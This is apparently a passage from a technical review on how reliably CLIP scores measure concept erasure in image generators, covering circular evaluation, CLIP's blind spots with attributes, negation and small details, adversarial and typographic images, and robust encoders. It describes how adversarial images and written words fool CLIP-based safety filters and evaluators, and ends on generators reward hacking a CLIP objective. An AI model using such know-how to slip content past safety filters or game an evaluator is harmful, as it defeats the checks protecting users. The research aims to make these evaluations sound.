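If a method trains an image generator to lower a CLIP similarity, a low similarity afterwards shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the target concept is gone. Training can also lower the score by making the generator produce unrelated pictures, damaged pictures, or pictures that CLIP scores low even though people still see the concept in them.

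CLIPErase is the clearest example, because its training lowers the dot product of images and captions, and its classification test uses the same dot product. Yang and colleagues classify photographs held back from training, which guards against simple memorisation but doesn't make the test independent of the training target. The YOLOv5 results are therefore better evidence of what happened in the generator.

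Fuchi and Takagi define erasure as "significantly decreasing text-image alignment for specific concepts", which nearly describes a low CLIP score. But they train on the U-Net's noise error, not on a CLIP similarity, so their CLIP scores aren't circular in this way.

CLIP can also influence a result when researchers use its scores to choose settings. AdvUnlearn has a weight that controls how strongly training protects ordinary prompts. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score on ordinary captions rose from 0.282 to 0.300, and the attack's success rate rose from 13 to 37 per cent. They chose 0.3 as a compromise and reported both measures at that setting. If they chose it using the final test prompts, the results would look slightly better than they should. The effect on the CLIP score must be small, since the score varied by only 0.018 across all the settings.

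Das and colleagues took more care, choosing the opposites for their unsafe concepts on different images from those in the final test. This protects against picking opposites that did well on particular images by luck. CLIP still has an influence, because the procedure tends to select opposites that CLIP separates well, and the chosen pair of labels then defines both the filter and the score that evaluates it.

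### Espresso, a CLIP filter judged by CLIP

Espresso leaves the generator alone and checks each finished image with a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14. It blocks an image when

$$\cos(v,c_{\text{target}})>\cos(v,c_{\text{anchor}})$$

and shows a fixed replacement image instead. Fine-tuning moves the text vectors for the target and the anchor further apart, so that adversarial prompts have more trouble getting an image past the filter.

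CLIP accuracy compares the same two cosines as the filter. If the fine-tuned CLIP also computed this score, the filter would block every image that the score would count as showing the target. The measured share of target images after filtering would then be zero, as long as the replacement image didn't count as the target. Images that passed the filter could still show the target, because the same CLIP would have misclassified them both times.

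Das and colleagues evaluate all the methods with a separate reference CLIP, the unmodified model from Stable Diffusion 1.4, to keep the filter's fine-tuned weights out of the effectiveness score. But the filter started from the same ViT-L/14 weights and uses the same two labels as the score, so the separation depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model.

Das and colleagues measured the average gap between an adversarial image's similarity to the target and its similarity to the anchor, apparently as cosine similarity multiplied by 100. For some concepts, this gap changed very little.

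| Target | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 10.28 | 16.82 |
| Violence | 4.45 | 6.92 |
| R2D2 | 5.79 | 8.35 |
| Captain Marvel | 5.46 | 5.48 |
| Taylor Swift | 4.79 | 4.87 |
| Elon Musk | 2.67 | 2.71 |

The filter and the reference CLIP appear to recognize Captain Marvel and the two celebrities in nearly the same way. If the filter misses Taylor Swift in an unusual picture, the reference CLIP will probably miss her too, and the picture will count as a successful erasure.

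This gives Espresso an advantage over methods that edit the generator. Before fine-tuning, its filter applies the same rule as the reference CLIP, so every image that passes must have a probability of at most one half for the target. Images from an edited generator have no such limit. In the comparison, Selective Amnesia scored 0.98 for R2D2 and Espresso scored 0.00. Part of this difference is probably real, since a filter can stop images that an edited model still produces. A score from an unrelated model would show how much of the difference remains.

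The results before fine-tuning also suggest that the published CLIP accuracies are average probabilities rather than shares of images. For Angelina Jolie, Espresso scored 0.12 without fine-tuning. A share of images should have been zero, unless the replacement image itself counted as showing her, but probabilities below one half could easily average 0.12.

The fine-tuned CLIP does enter the measure of how well Espresso preserves ordinary images. This measure, the normalised CLIP score, divides a similarity from the tested system's CLIP by one from the reference CLIP:

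$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\cos(v_{\text{tested}},t_{\text{tested}})}{\cos(v_{\text{reference}},t_{\text{reference}})}$$

Espresso doesn't alter the images it lets through. If both similarities are for the same unblocked image, their ratio can fall below 1 only because fine-tuning changed the scorer. In that case, scoring Espresso with its own fine-tuned model would make it look worse.

Under this reading, ESD should score exactly 1 because it leaves CLIP unchanged, but the paper reports 0.82. The denominator may use the original model's image instead. Espresso's low score of 0.37 for "Nemo" could therefore come from wrongly blocked images, the altered CLIP, or both.

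Das and colleagues use a less circular measure to compare Espresso with Unsafe Diffusion, the older filter. They take images generated from prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures and count how many get past each filter. The labels appear to come from the prompts, so the measure doesn't rely on CLIP to determine which images should have been blocked.

| Concept | Unsafe Diffusion, share not blocked | Espresso, share not blocked |
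|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% |
| Disturbing content | 89% | 53% |
| Hateful content | 100% | 42% |

Espresso still does better than the older filter on all four concepts, although it lets through about half of the disturbing images. Some of the prompts may have produced harmless images, which a good filter should allow, so the true miss rates of both filters may be lower than these figures.

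## Which combinations and details does CLIP miss?

CLIP can misjudge a picture even when it has no connection with the erasure. It recognises most everyday objects, but it often gets wrong which object has which colour, who is doing what to whom, and whether a caption affirms or denies something. These weaknesses matter when the target concept is a combination or a small detail, and when researchers use CLIP to check what else the erasure damaged.

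### Why training leaves these gaps

CLIP reduces a whole picture to one vector and a whole caption to another. The image vector could record that a car is red and a bus is blue, but training encourages this only if it helps match pictures with captions. Suppose a batch contains a picture of a horse eating grass. The other captions might describe kitchens, shoes and football matches, so recognising "horse" and "grass" is enough to pick the right one. The caption "the grass is eating the horse" almost never appears, so training rarely penalises a model for ignoring word order.

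Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP and similar models can match captions with pictures without using word order or visual arrangement. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets and, in a separate test, cut the pictures into strips or squares and shuffled those. Most models did only slightly worse, so a model can do well at this kind of matching without using order or arrangement. They hypothesize that CLIP's training caused its weaknesses, but this result doesn't prove it.

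### Relations and attributes

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built 400 test items, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both pictures, and the image score if it picks the right picture for both captions. With image vectors $v_0,v_1$ and caption vectors $c_0,c_1$, the image score requires

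$$\cos(v_0,c_0)>\cos(v_1,c_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(v_1,c_1)>\cos(v_0,c_1)$$

The group score requires all four comparisons to be right.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

The image score is the most relevant to erasure, because researchers who compare models by CLIP score also hold the text fixed and compare pictures. CLIP did worse than chance on the image score because one picture often had the higher cosine similarity with both captions. When the two pictures came from the same photo series, with similar people and backgrounds, CLIP's image score was zero. The difference between two pictures' CLIP scores can therefore come mostly from features that have nothing to do with the relation the text describes.

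Winoground is small, and some of its items require common sense or unusual readings of a phrase. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a benchmark, ARO, with more than 50,000 simpler cases. In its attribute test, a model is given a picture and chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 62 per cent of cases, where guessing gives 50. It averaged 56 per cent on spatial relations and 61 per cent on verbs. Another vision-language model, BLIP, scored 88 per cent on attributes, so the pictures contained enough information to answer.

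Many of these wrong captions are absurd, so a model could score well just by avoiding odd sentences. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from existing benchmarks to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. These models beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the picture.

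Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions for photographs from MS-COCO. They removed any that happened to be true, then balanced the rest so that models that saw only the captions scored at chance. The resulting benchmark has 7,512 questions, each a choice between a correct caption and a wrong one.

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP ViT-L/14 | People |
|---|---|---|
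| One object replaced | 94.1% | 100% |
| One attribute replaced | 79.2% | 99% |
| One relation replaced | 65.2% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 60.2% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 62.3% | 100% |
| An absent object added | 78.3% | 99% |
| A wrong attribute added | 71.5% | 99% |

CLIP is good at detecting when a caption names the wrong object, but only slightly better than chance at detecting when the right words are attached to the wrong things. The object-swap test has 246 items, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between CLIP's score and people's.

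Suppose a researcher erases "red car" from a generator that should still draw other cars and other red things. After the erasure, the generator responds to the prompt "a red car on a city street" by drawing a blue car beside a red bus. The picture contains a car and something red, so it may get a high CLIP score for "a red car", which would wrongly suggest that the erasure failed.

If the picture showed only a blue car, choosing between "a red car" and "a blue car" would resemble the replaced-attribute test, which CLIP handles fairly well. The red bus makes the choice closer to the swapped-attribute test. CLIP is less likely to miss a real red car when the label is just "a red car", because the car matches both words. But if the labels were "a red car and a blue bus" and "a blue car and a red bus", CLIP could easily miss a red car or detect one that isn't there.

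Targets defined by a relation have the same problem. A developer might want to remove "a child smoking a cigarette" but keep children and cigarettes. A picture of an adult smoking beside a child contains the same elements, so the likely error is again a false alarm.

### Small objects and fine details

CLIP is more likely to miss a small target in the background. Stable Diffusion 1.x generates images 512 pixels wide, and CLIP usually shrinks them to 224. A parachute 64 pixels wide shrinks to 28, which is narrower than one patch in ViT-B/32. In ViT-L/14, it would fill about four of the 256 patches. The parachute still affects the image vector, but so do the mountains, the sky and everything else in the picture.

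None of these benchmarks directly measures how often CLIP misses small objects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept only cases in which both objects took up a meaningful part of the picture, then cropped the picture around them. *Auto-Comp* (2026) provides the nearest evidence by comparing how models perform on plain pictures and realistic scenes. The realistic scenes almost always made it harder for models to match colours with objects, although they helped with spatial relations. This suggests that clutter can hide a detail, but it doesn't show how often CLIP would detect a distant parachute.

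A background can also lead CLIP to indicate an object that is absent. In SugarCrepe's added-object test, CLIP scored the caption naming an absent object higher than the correct caption in about 22 per cent of cases. One of the test's false captions mentions a trash can that is missing from a picture of a fire hydrant on a city sidewalk. If a researcher had erased trash cans from a generator, CLIP might still indicate one in a similar picture because the rest of the street scene fits the caption.

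CLIP also has trouble with some differences that are large enough to see. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two image collections for pairs of pictures that look almost identical to CLIP but not to DINOv2, a network trained only on images. The two pictures' CLIP vectors had to have a cosine above 0.95, and their DINOv2 vectors a cosine below 0.6. The researchers then wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7 per cent of them correctly.

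The researchers then tested CLIP models on 15 pairs of pictures for each of nine kinds of visual difference. A model got credit for a pair only if it matched both pictures with the right descriptions. Random guessing would do this 25 per cent of the time if the two choices were independent.

| Visual difference | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN ViT-H/14, best overall |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 13.3% | 20.0% |
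| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| State or condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Number of objects | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Position and context | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Structure | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Written text | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Average | 19.3% | 39.3% |

These percentages don't measure how often CLIP misses details in ordinary pictures, because the benchmark started from pairs that ViT-L/14 had encoded almost identically. Each pair also changes a category's result by 6.7 points, so small differences mean little. But the test shows that such pairs exist and that larger models still have trouble with many of them. Two image vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, so they may contain information that a comparison with a short text doesn't reveal.

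Missing details matters when the target and anchor differ only in detail. For example, a researcher might erase "Siamese cat" and use "cat" as the anchor. If CLIP gives both kinds of cat nearly the same vector, it will tend to choose the same label for both. Labeling them all "cat" would miss every surviving Siamese and make the erasure look complete, while labeling them all "Siamese cat" would make every ordinary cat a false alarm. A missed detection is more likely for a logo such as a Lexus badge, because the badge occupies a small part of the car and almost everything else in the picture fits the anchor "car".

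*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts that includes many such close neighbours. The researchers erase "cat" and check that the model can still draw a tiger, or erase "goldfish" and check guppies and koi. They use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. On images from the original model, it recognised 83.3 per cent of the targets in the group that includes goldfish, and 72.3 per cent of the artists' styles. As with the logos in the EMMA benchmark, CLIP may have missed some targets because Stable Diffusion drew them badly.

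### Labels with "not" or "without"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons against having CLIP choose between "a photo of a dog" and "a photo without a dog" when a target has no obvious anchor. In the paper's benchmark, NegBench, a model chooses one of four descriptions of a picture. The descriptions cover what the picture includes, what it doesn't include, or both.

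The highest score among the standard and specially trained CLIP models compared was 39 per cent, while guessing gives 25 per cent. On pictures from the VOC2007 dataset, OpenAI's CLIP got 82 per cent of the questions right when the correct answer was affirmative, but only 3 per cent when it was a negation.

A model that ignores the word "not" can score far below chance. Suppose a picture shows a sofa but no dog, and the correct answer is "This image does not include a dog". A model that uses only the nouns would choose "This image does not include a sofa", because the picture shows a sofa. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the models often made this mistake.

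When the alternative label is "a photo without a dog", the main danger is a missed detection. The word "dog" gives that label a high similarity to pictures of dogs, which a researcher would read as evidence that the dog is gone. The two labels may also have such similar vectors that a small effect of the wording decides between them. If "a photo without a dog" scored 0.002 higher in cosine similarity for every image, CLIP accuracy would be zero whether or not the images showed dogs, and if the other label had that lead, every image would count as a dog.

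Alhamoud and colleagues also ran a test on chest X-rays that is closer to checking for erasure. They asked two medical vision-language models to choose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Performance dropped by 15.8 per cent for one model and 33.2 per cent for the other, compared with a choice between two named conditions. The test didn't include OpenAI's CLIP.

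One likely reason CLIP misses negation is that its training data contains few examples of it. People rarely mention what a photograph doesn't show, and at most 0.7 per cent of the captions used for pretraining contain a negation, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

### Do CLIP's successors do better?

Newer models handle combinations better, but the improvement is uneven. SigLIP, a CLIP-like family from Google, uses a training loss that scores each picture-caption pair separately instead of ranking the captions in a batch. *Auto-Comp* found that models trained this way consistently beat those trained with CLIP's standard loss. The best models were also trained on a different dataset, WebLI, so the loss may not explain all of their advantage. In *CompoSET* (2026), which tests models on single changes, the SO400M version of SigLIP 2 scores higher than OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on nine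 of ten measures.

Negation has proved harder to fix. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement from enlarging a CLIP model from 86 million to 632 million parameters, or from switching to SigLIP or the newer AIMV2. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of artificial captions with negations helped. *Not Just What's There* warns that such fine-tuning can overwrite other things the model has learned, and proposes a separate module for negation instead.

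Training CLIP to recognise combinations can also seem more effective than it is. Hsieh and colleagues re-tested NegCLIP, which trains CLIP with deliberately wrong captions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on captions with one word replaced raised accuracy on an older style of replacement test from 77.1 to 94.5 per cent. The increase on SugarCrepe's replacement test was only from 84.8 to 88.3 per cent, so the model had apparently learned to recognise badly made captions.

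Later work has found problems with SugarCrepe too. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) calls it "hackable" and treats its successor, SugarCrepe++, as more reliable. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption with different wording, so a model can't succeed just by detecting which words changed. The same paper warns that many improved models are trained on MS-COCO, the source of the test pictures.

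The older results remain relevant, even if newer CLIP models do better, because researchers still use the older ones. In 2025, for example, Lu and colleagues scored erased models with ViT-B/32, the version that Thrush and colleagues had tested on Winoground three years earlier.

### What compositional prompts reveal about erased models

Prompts with several objects or attributes also expose failures that simple prompts miss. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". The study generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion and with versions edited by six erasure methods, then checked the images with CLIP and with three models that answer questions about pictures: Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2.

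For the four methods with published results on erasing "cup", CLIP detected a cup in 8 to 10 per cent of images when the prompt was just "cup". Averaged over all the targets and their variants, such as "red cup", the detection rate was 23 to 34 per cent for the six methods, compared with 93 per cent for the original model. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing a bird for the prompt "bird" but not for "red bird". CLIP detected these failures, but a test that used only the target's name as the prompt would have missed them.

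Saha and colleagues also tested whether an erased object's attributes move to another object in the image. After erasing "couch", they used prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" and checked whether the potted plant was blue.

| Model | Erased object with its attribute, by CLIP | Other object with that attribute, by CLIP | Other object with that attribute, by BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
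| Original | 92.2% | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| UCE | 31.6% | 52.1% | 52.9% |
| RECE | 24.4% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| MACE | 29.3% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 33.0% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| ESD | 32.9% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.5% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

They conclude that erasure makes attributes leak to other objects. CLIP's own weakness with attributes should make the increase in leakage after erasure look too small. CLIP could mistake a blue couch beside a green plant for a blue plant, and so count a leak that didn't happen. The original model draws the couch more often than the erased models do, so this error should mainly raise the original model's 35 per cent.

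The increase could look too large if the second object appears more often after erasure. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 0.351 on two-object prompts in GenEval, a benchmark of simple combinations. The model often leaves out one of the objects. If an erased model stops drawing the couch, it may draw the plant more often. More images could then contain a blue plant even if each plant were no more likely to be blue. To separate these effects, researchers would need to count blue plants only among the images that contain a plant. Saha and colleagues do show examples of real leakage, including a wooden bird drawn after the erasure of "bench".

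CLIP and the question-answering models agree closely, so it is less likely that CLIP alone produced the pattern. BLIP's agreement is especially useful because a BLIP model did much better than CLIP on ARO's attribute test. To measure CLIP's accuracy, people would still have to label which object in each image has the attribute.

Komaei Koma and colleagues examined damage to images from prompts unrelated to the target. They compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to remove nudity, using prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They also rewrote prompts likely to produce nudity to make them harmless, and scored the images with B-VQA, which asks a BLIP model questions about the prompt. For a separate set of harmless prompts from Six-CD, they used the CLIP score.

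| Model | GenEval, one object | GenEval, two objects | CLIP score, harmless prompts | B-VQA, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.925 | 0.351 | 0.247 | 0.273 |
| UCE | 0.928 | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.268 |
| ESD | 0.903 | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.248 |
| MACE | 0.897 | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.173 |
| SalUn | 0.328 | 0.035 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| EraseDiff | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.140 | 0.020 |

UCE, ESD and MACE still drew single objects almost as well as the original model, but did clearly worse with pairs. SalUn and EraseDiff, which change the generator more aggressively, had perfect scores for removing nudity but lost much of the ability to draw even one object.

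EraseDiff's CLIP score fell by 43 per cent and its B-VQA score by 93 per cent, but this difference is weak evidence that CLIP is insensitive. The two measures used different prompts, and unrelated pictures can have a CLIP score well above zero. EraseDiff's CLIP score of 0.140 may be close to the lowest that a ruined model would get on these prompts, in which case the 43 per cent drop covers nearly the whole available range. Across the 17 edited models, the two measures also have a rank correlation of about 0.87, so the models with the lowest B-VQA scores generally had low CLIP scores too.

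The same scale problem affects one of the paper's conclusions about the generators. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, average performance fell by 41 per cent for positions in the picture, 29 per cent for colours and only 7 per cent for non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another. Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that the non-spatial category is the most stable. However, the benchmark's standard procedure scores that category with CLIP, and the original model's score of 0.308 is typical of a raw cosine. The small drop may therefore reflect CLIP's narrow range and its weakness with relations as much as the models' ability to draw them. Researchers could test this by scoring the same images with CLIP and a question-answering model, then comparing both sets of scores with human labels.

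## Can an image mislead CLIP while people still see the concept?

CLIP has trouble with negation and small details even in ordinary pictures. People can also make adversarial images, which are designed to make CLIP misjudge them. These affect how CLIP scores a finished picture, unlike adversarial prompts, which get the generator to draw an erased concept again.

In a test of erasure, an adversarial image can make CLIP miss a concept that is present, which gives false evidence of erasure, or detect one that is absent, which hides an erasure that worked. A missed detection is worse for someone who relies on the erasure, because the model goes into use with the concept still in it.

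Changes that people would hardly notice can mislead CLIP. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested CLIP on images whose colour values had each changed by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 2.7 per cent.

### Why small changes can move the vector far

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so CLIP's image encoder receives $n=150{,}528$ numbers. For small changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ to those numbers, the cosine with a text vector $t$ changes by approximately

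$$\cos(v(x+\delta),t)-\cos(v(x),t)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,g_i$$

where $x$ is the original image, $v(x)$ is its vector and $g_i$ is the rate at which the cosine changes with the $i$-th number.

Suppose that moving any one value by a single level changes the cosine by 0.000002. If every value moves one level in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the cosine typically changes by about 0.0008. If every value moves in the direction that lowers the cosine, the changes add up to about 0.30, as large as the cosine of a good match. The approximation breaks down for changes that large because each value's effect on the cosine changes along the way, but it explains why random noise barely affects the cosine and a coordinated pattern can lower it a lot.

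Photographs almost never contain such patterns, so training did little to make CLIP ignore them. A change much smaller than 0.30 can also make an erasure result wrong. In the invented Grumpy Cat example, "cat" led "Grumpy Cat" by only 0.01.

### Words written in the picture

Some adversarial images can be made with just a pen. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) showed that CLIP often labels a picture by the words written in it, and they called exploiting this a typographic attack. When they put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they drew dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

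In another example, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. If these are zero-shot probabilities with a logit scale of 100, the image's cosine similarity to "iPod" was about 0.06 higher than its similarity to "meerkat". That gap is larger than the average drop in similarity from erasing a concept, which Chen and colleagues' results suggest is about 0.04.

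CLIP probably learned to recognize written words because web captions often repeat the words on a sign, a book cover or a package. These individual examples don't give an error rate for pictures containing writing.

Writing can also appear in a generated picture without anyone planning an attack. A model that no longer draws Grumpy Cat might still draw a mug or poster with the cat's name on it, and CLIP could then wrongly classify the picture as Grumpy Cat. Similarly, if a model adds Van Gogh's signature to a landscape in an unrelated style, CLIP could classify the landscape as a Van Gogh. Conversely, if the erased model still drew Grumpy Cat but put a sign reading "dog" next to him, the sign could make CLIP less likely to choose "Grumpy Cat".

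Whether the written name is a false alarm depends on what the developer wanted to erase. If the target is a cartoon character, a high score for a mug with only the character's name on it is a false alarm. For a brand such as Lexus, the developer may have wanted to remove the lettering itself, in which case a high score would be correct. Stable Diffusion 1.x rarely draws legible words, so the problem should be smaller than in newer generators that spell well. There appears to be no published count of how often erased models write the target's name.

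### Single images that match many captions

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made images that CLIP matches with many unrelated captions at once. In their first experiment, the captions were the titles and painters of ten famous artworks, including the "Mona Lisa" and "The Starry Night". They made one image with each of three methods, using a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images.

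| Image | Cosine with the ten captions |
|---|---|
| The painting that belongs to the caption | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Made without access to CLIP's weights | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| An existing picture, altered | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Made from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |

The image made from random pixels is unrecognisable to people, yet its CLIP score for "The Starry Night" was far higher than the painting's own. With a fixed threshold of 0.265, all ten paintings would count as present in the random-pixel image.

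A second experiment targeted 25 ImageNet classes. The single image outscored between 97.9 and 99.9 per cent of the real photographs of those classes, depending on the method. It also outscored between 74 and 89 per cent of the photographs in the other 975 classes.

One image can match many captions because CLIP's text vectors all have something in common. If $m$ text vectors each have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, their average direction has a cosine with every one of them of

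$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

For ten captions and $\rho=0.5$, this is 0.74. The vectors of real pictures are never close to that direction. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions (the modality gap), so even a well-matched image and caption have a cosine of only about 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues proposed that an image unlike any real picture could be closer to the texts than real pictures are.

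To test this, they shifted the two groups of vectors towards each other. The image made from random pixels then outscored 3.2 per cent of the photographs, down from 99.9 per cent. That drop is weak support, since almost any change to a model might spoil an image designed for the old version. The new images they made for the shifted model are better evidence. These outscored only 39 to 63 per cent of the photographs, so narrowing the gap made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

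A person would reject most of these images at once. They matter for erasure mainly because they show that a high score, even one above any real picture's, doesn't prove that the target is there. The method that worked without CLIP's weights made its images with Stable Diffusion's own decoder, so that decoder can produce pictures that mislead CLIP. The researchers searched for suitable latents directly and never ran the U-Net, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt would lead to such a picture.

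### Does a second CLIP model catch the error?

Recent results seem to conflict on whether scoring an image with a second CLIP model can reveal that it misled the first.

Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that images altered to mislead one of OpenAI's CLIP models mostly failed to mislead CLIP models with other architectures. The alterations changed pixel values by at most 1 level in 255. ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20 per cent of its performance on several of the eight datasets. The models built on ResNets, an older type of network, were less resistant than the vision transformers.

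Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found much stronger transfer. They made one pattern that can be added to any picture and tested it on nine CLIP models that they had not used to make it. These included OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which erasure papers often use as scorers, and a SigLIP model. The nine models lost an average of 75.6 per cent of their original accuracy across eight datasets (a fall from 80 to 20 per cent would be a 75 per cent loss).

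The two attacks differed in strength. Huang and colleagues allowed each colour value to move by up to 12 levels instead of 1, and drew on a pool of 64 CLIP models to design the pattern. The size of the pool made a clear difference:

| CLIP models in the pool | Average share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

Even a pattern based on a single CLIP model cut the other models' accuracy by almost half, so the larger change to the pixels probably explains much of the disagreement with Fu and colleagues.

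Huang and colleagues also made patterns that steer CLIP towards a chosen text, which could cause false alarms. They added that text to each dataset's list of labels, and the nine models ranked it first for 80.4 per cent of the images on average. The rate was 100 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has only nine or ten other labels, and 57.2 per cent on ImageNet.

A second CLIP model can therefore expose errors specific to one model, but not errors that come from features many CLIP models share. Typographic errors may be shared, since all these models learned from similar web captions.

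Replacing CLIP with a model that answers questions about pictures doesn't guarantee independence from CLIP either, because many such models use a CLIP image encoder. LLaVA, for example, uses the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Huang and colleagues' pattern lowered a standard measure of caption quality on MS-COCO by 30 per cent for LLaVA and 64 per cent for BLIP-2.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with visible patches placed in driving scenes. It attributes most of the transfer between models to shared image encoding. OmniDrive, which uses a CLIP variant called EVA-CLIP, was somewhat better isolated than two models with ordinary CLIP encoders, but one of its low transfer rates was still 0.75. A researcher who wants an independent judge should therefore check its image encoder, not only its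 name.

### CLIP encoders trained to resist

The main defence is adversarial training, in which researchers fine-tune CLIP on images that mislead it. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes a version called FARE. It trains a new image encoder $v_{\text{new}}$ so that altered images keep roughly the vectors that the original encoder $v_{\text{orig}}$ gave them before the alteration:

$$L=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert v_{\text{new}}(x+\delta)-v_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

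The maximum means that training uses the most damaging change it can find within the limit $\varepsilon$. The method needs no labels and takes about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP. Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, the encoder still works with CLIP's original text vectors. An earlier method, TeCoA, uses labelled images and matches altered versions of them with the text vectors of their labels.

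*Diversifying Counterattacks* compares these encoders under the attack that reduced ordinary CLIP to 2.7 per cent. PMG-AFT is another method of adversarial training.

| Encoder | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| TeCoA | 40.2% | 26.5% |

All three trained encoders resist the attack better but recognise fewer objects in normal pictures. FARE loses about 10 percentage points of accuracy and TeCoA about 21. According to *LORE* (2025), the loss grows when an encoder is trained against stronger changes. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) attributes the trade-off to adversarial training making the encoder orders of magnitude less sensitive to pixel changes, so that it captures less of what is in the picture.

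Newer methods lose less accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on captioned web images instead of a classification dataset, and reports 56 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and about 34 per cent on attacked ones. It used ViT-B/16 and its own set of 14 datasets, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table. *Diversifying Counterattacks* leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and alters each suspicious image before classifying it, to cancel the attack. Accuracy was 59.6 per cent on unaltered images and 46.0 per cent on attacked ones, although an attacker who planned for this step might reduce the second figure.

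The protection is also narrow. Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of universal pattern on FARE and TeCoA. The numbers are the share of accuracy lost, and the column for ordinary encoders is the average for the nine CLIP models in their main test.

| Kind of change | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value, by at most 12 levels | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Any colour value, with a penalty on the total change | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
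| A patch that covers part of the picture | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Both encoders were trained only against faint noise, and neither had any useful resistance to patches. A word written in an image is more like a patch than faint noise, so there is little reason to expect these encoders not to be misled by it.

Researchers have also trained CLIP's text encoder to resist altered wording. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that attacks that change the image and the text together could still succeed. Such attacks matter less for erasure, because the researcher chooses the labels.

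For a test of erasure, the loss on normal pictures may matter more than the gain. An encoder that recognises fewer objects could miss more images that still show the target concept, making the erasure look better than it was. These comparisons used standard datasets, so they don't show how well a robust encoder performs on images from models that have had a concept erased.

### Could this happen without an attacker?

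Adversarial images can appear without anyone intending them. If a training procedure rewards a generator for lowering CLIP's similarity to "Grumpy Cat", any change that lowers the similarity earns the reward, including one that people can't see. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rising score for images that people judge to be worse.

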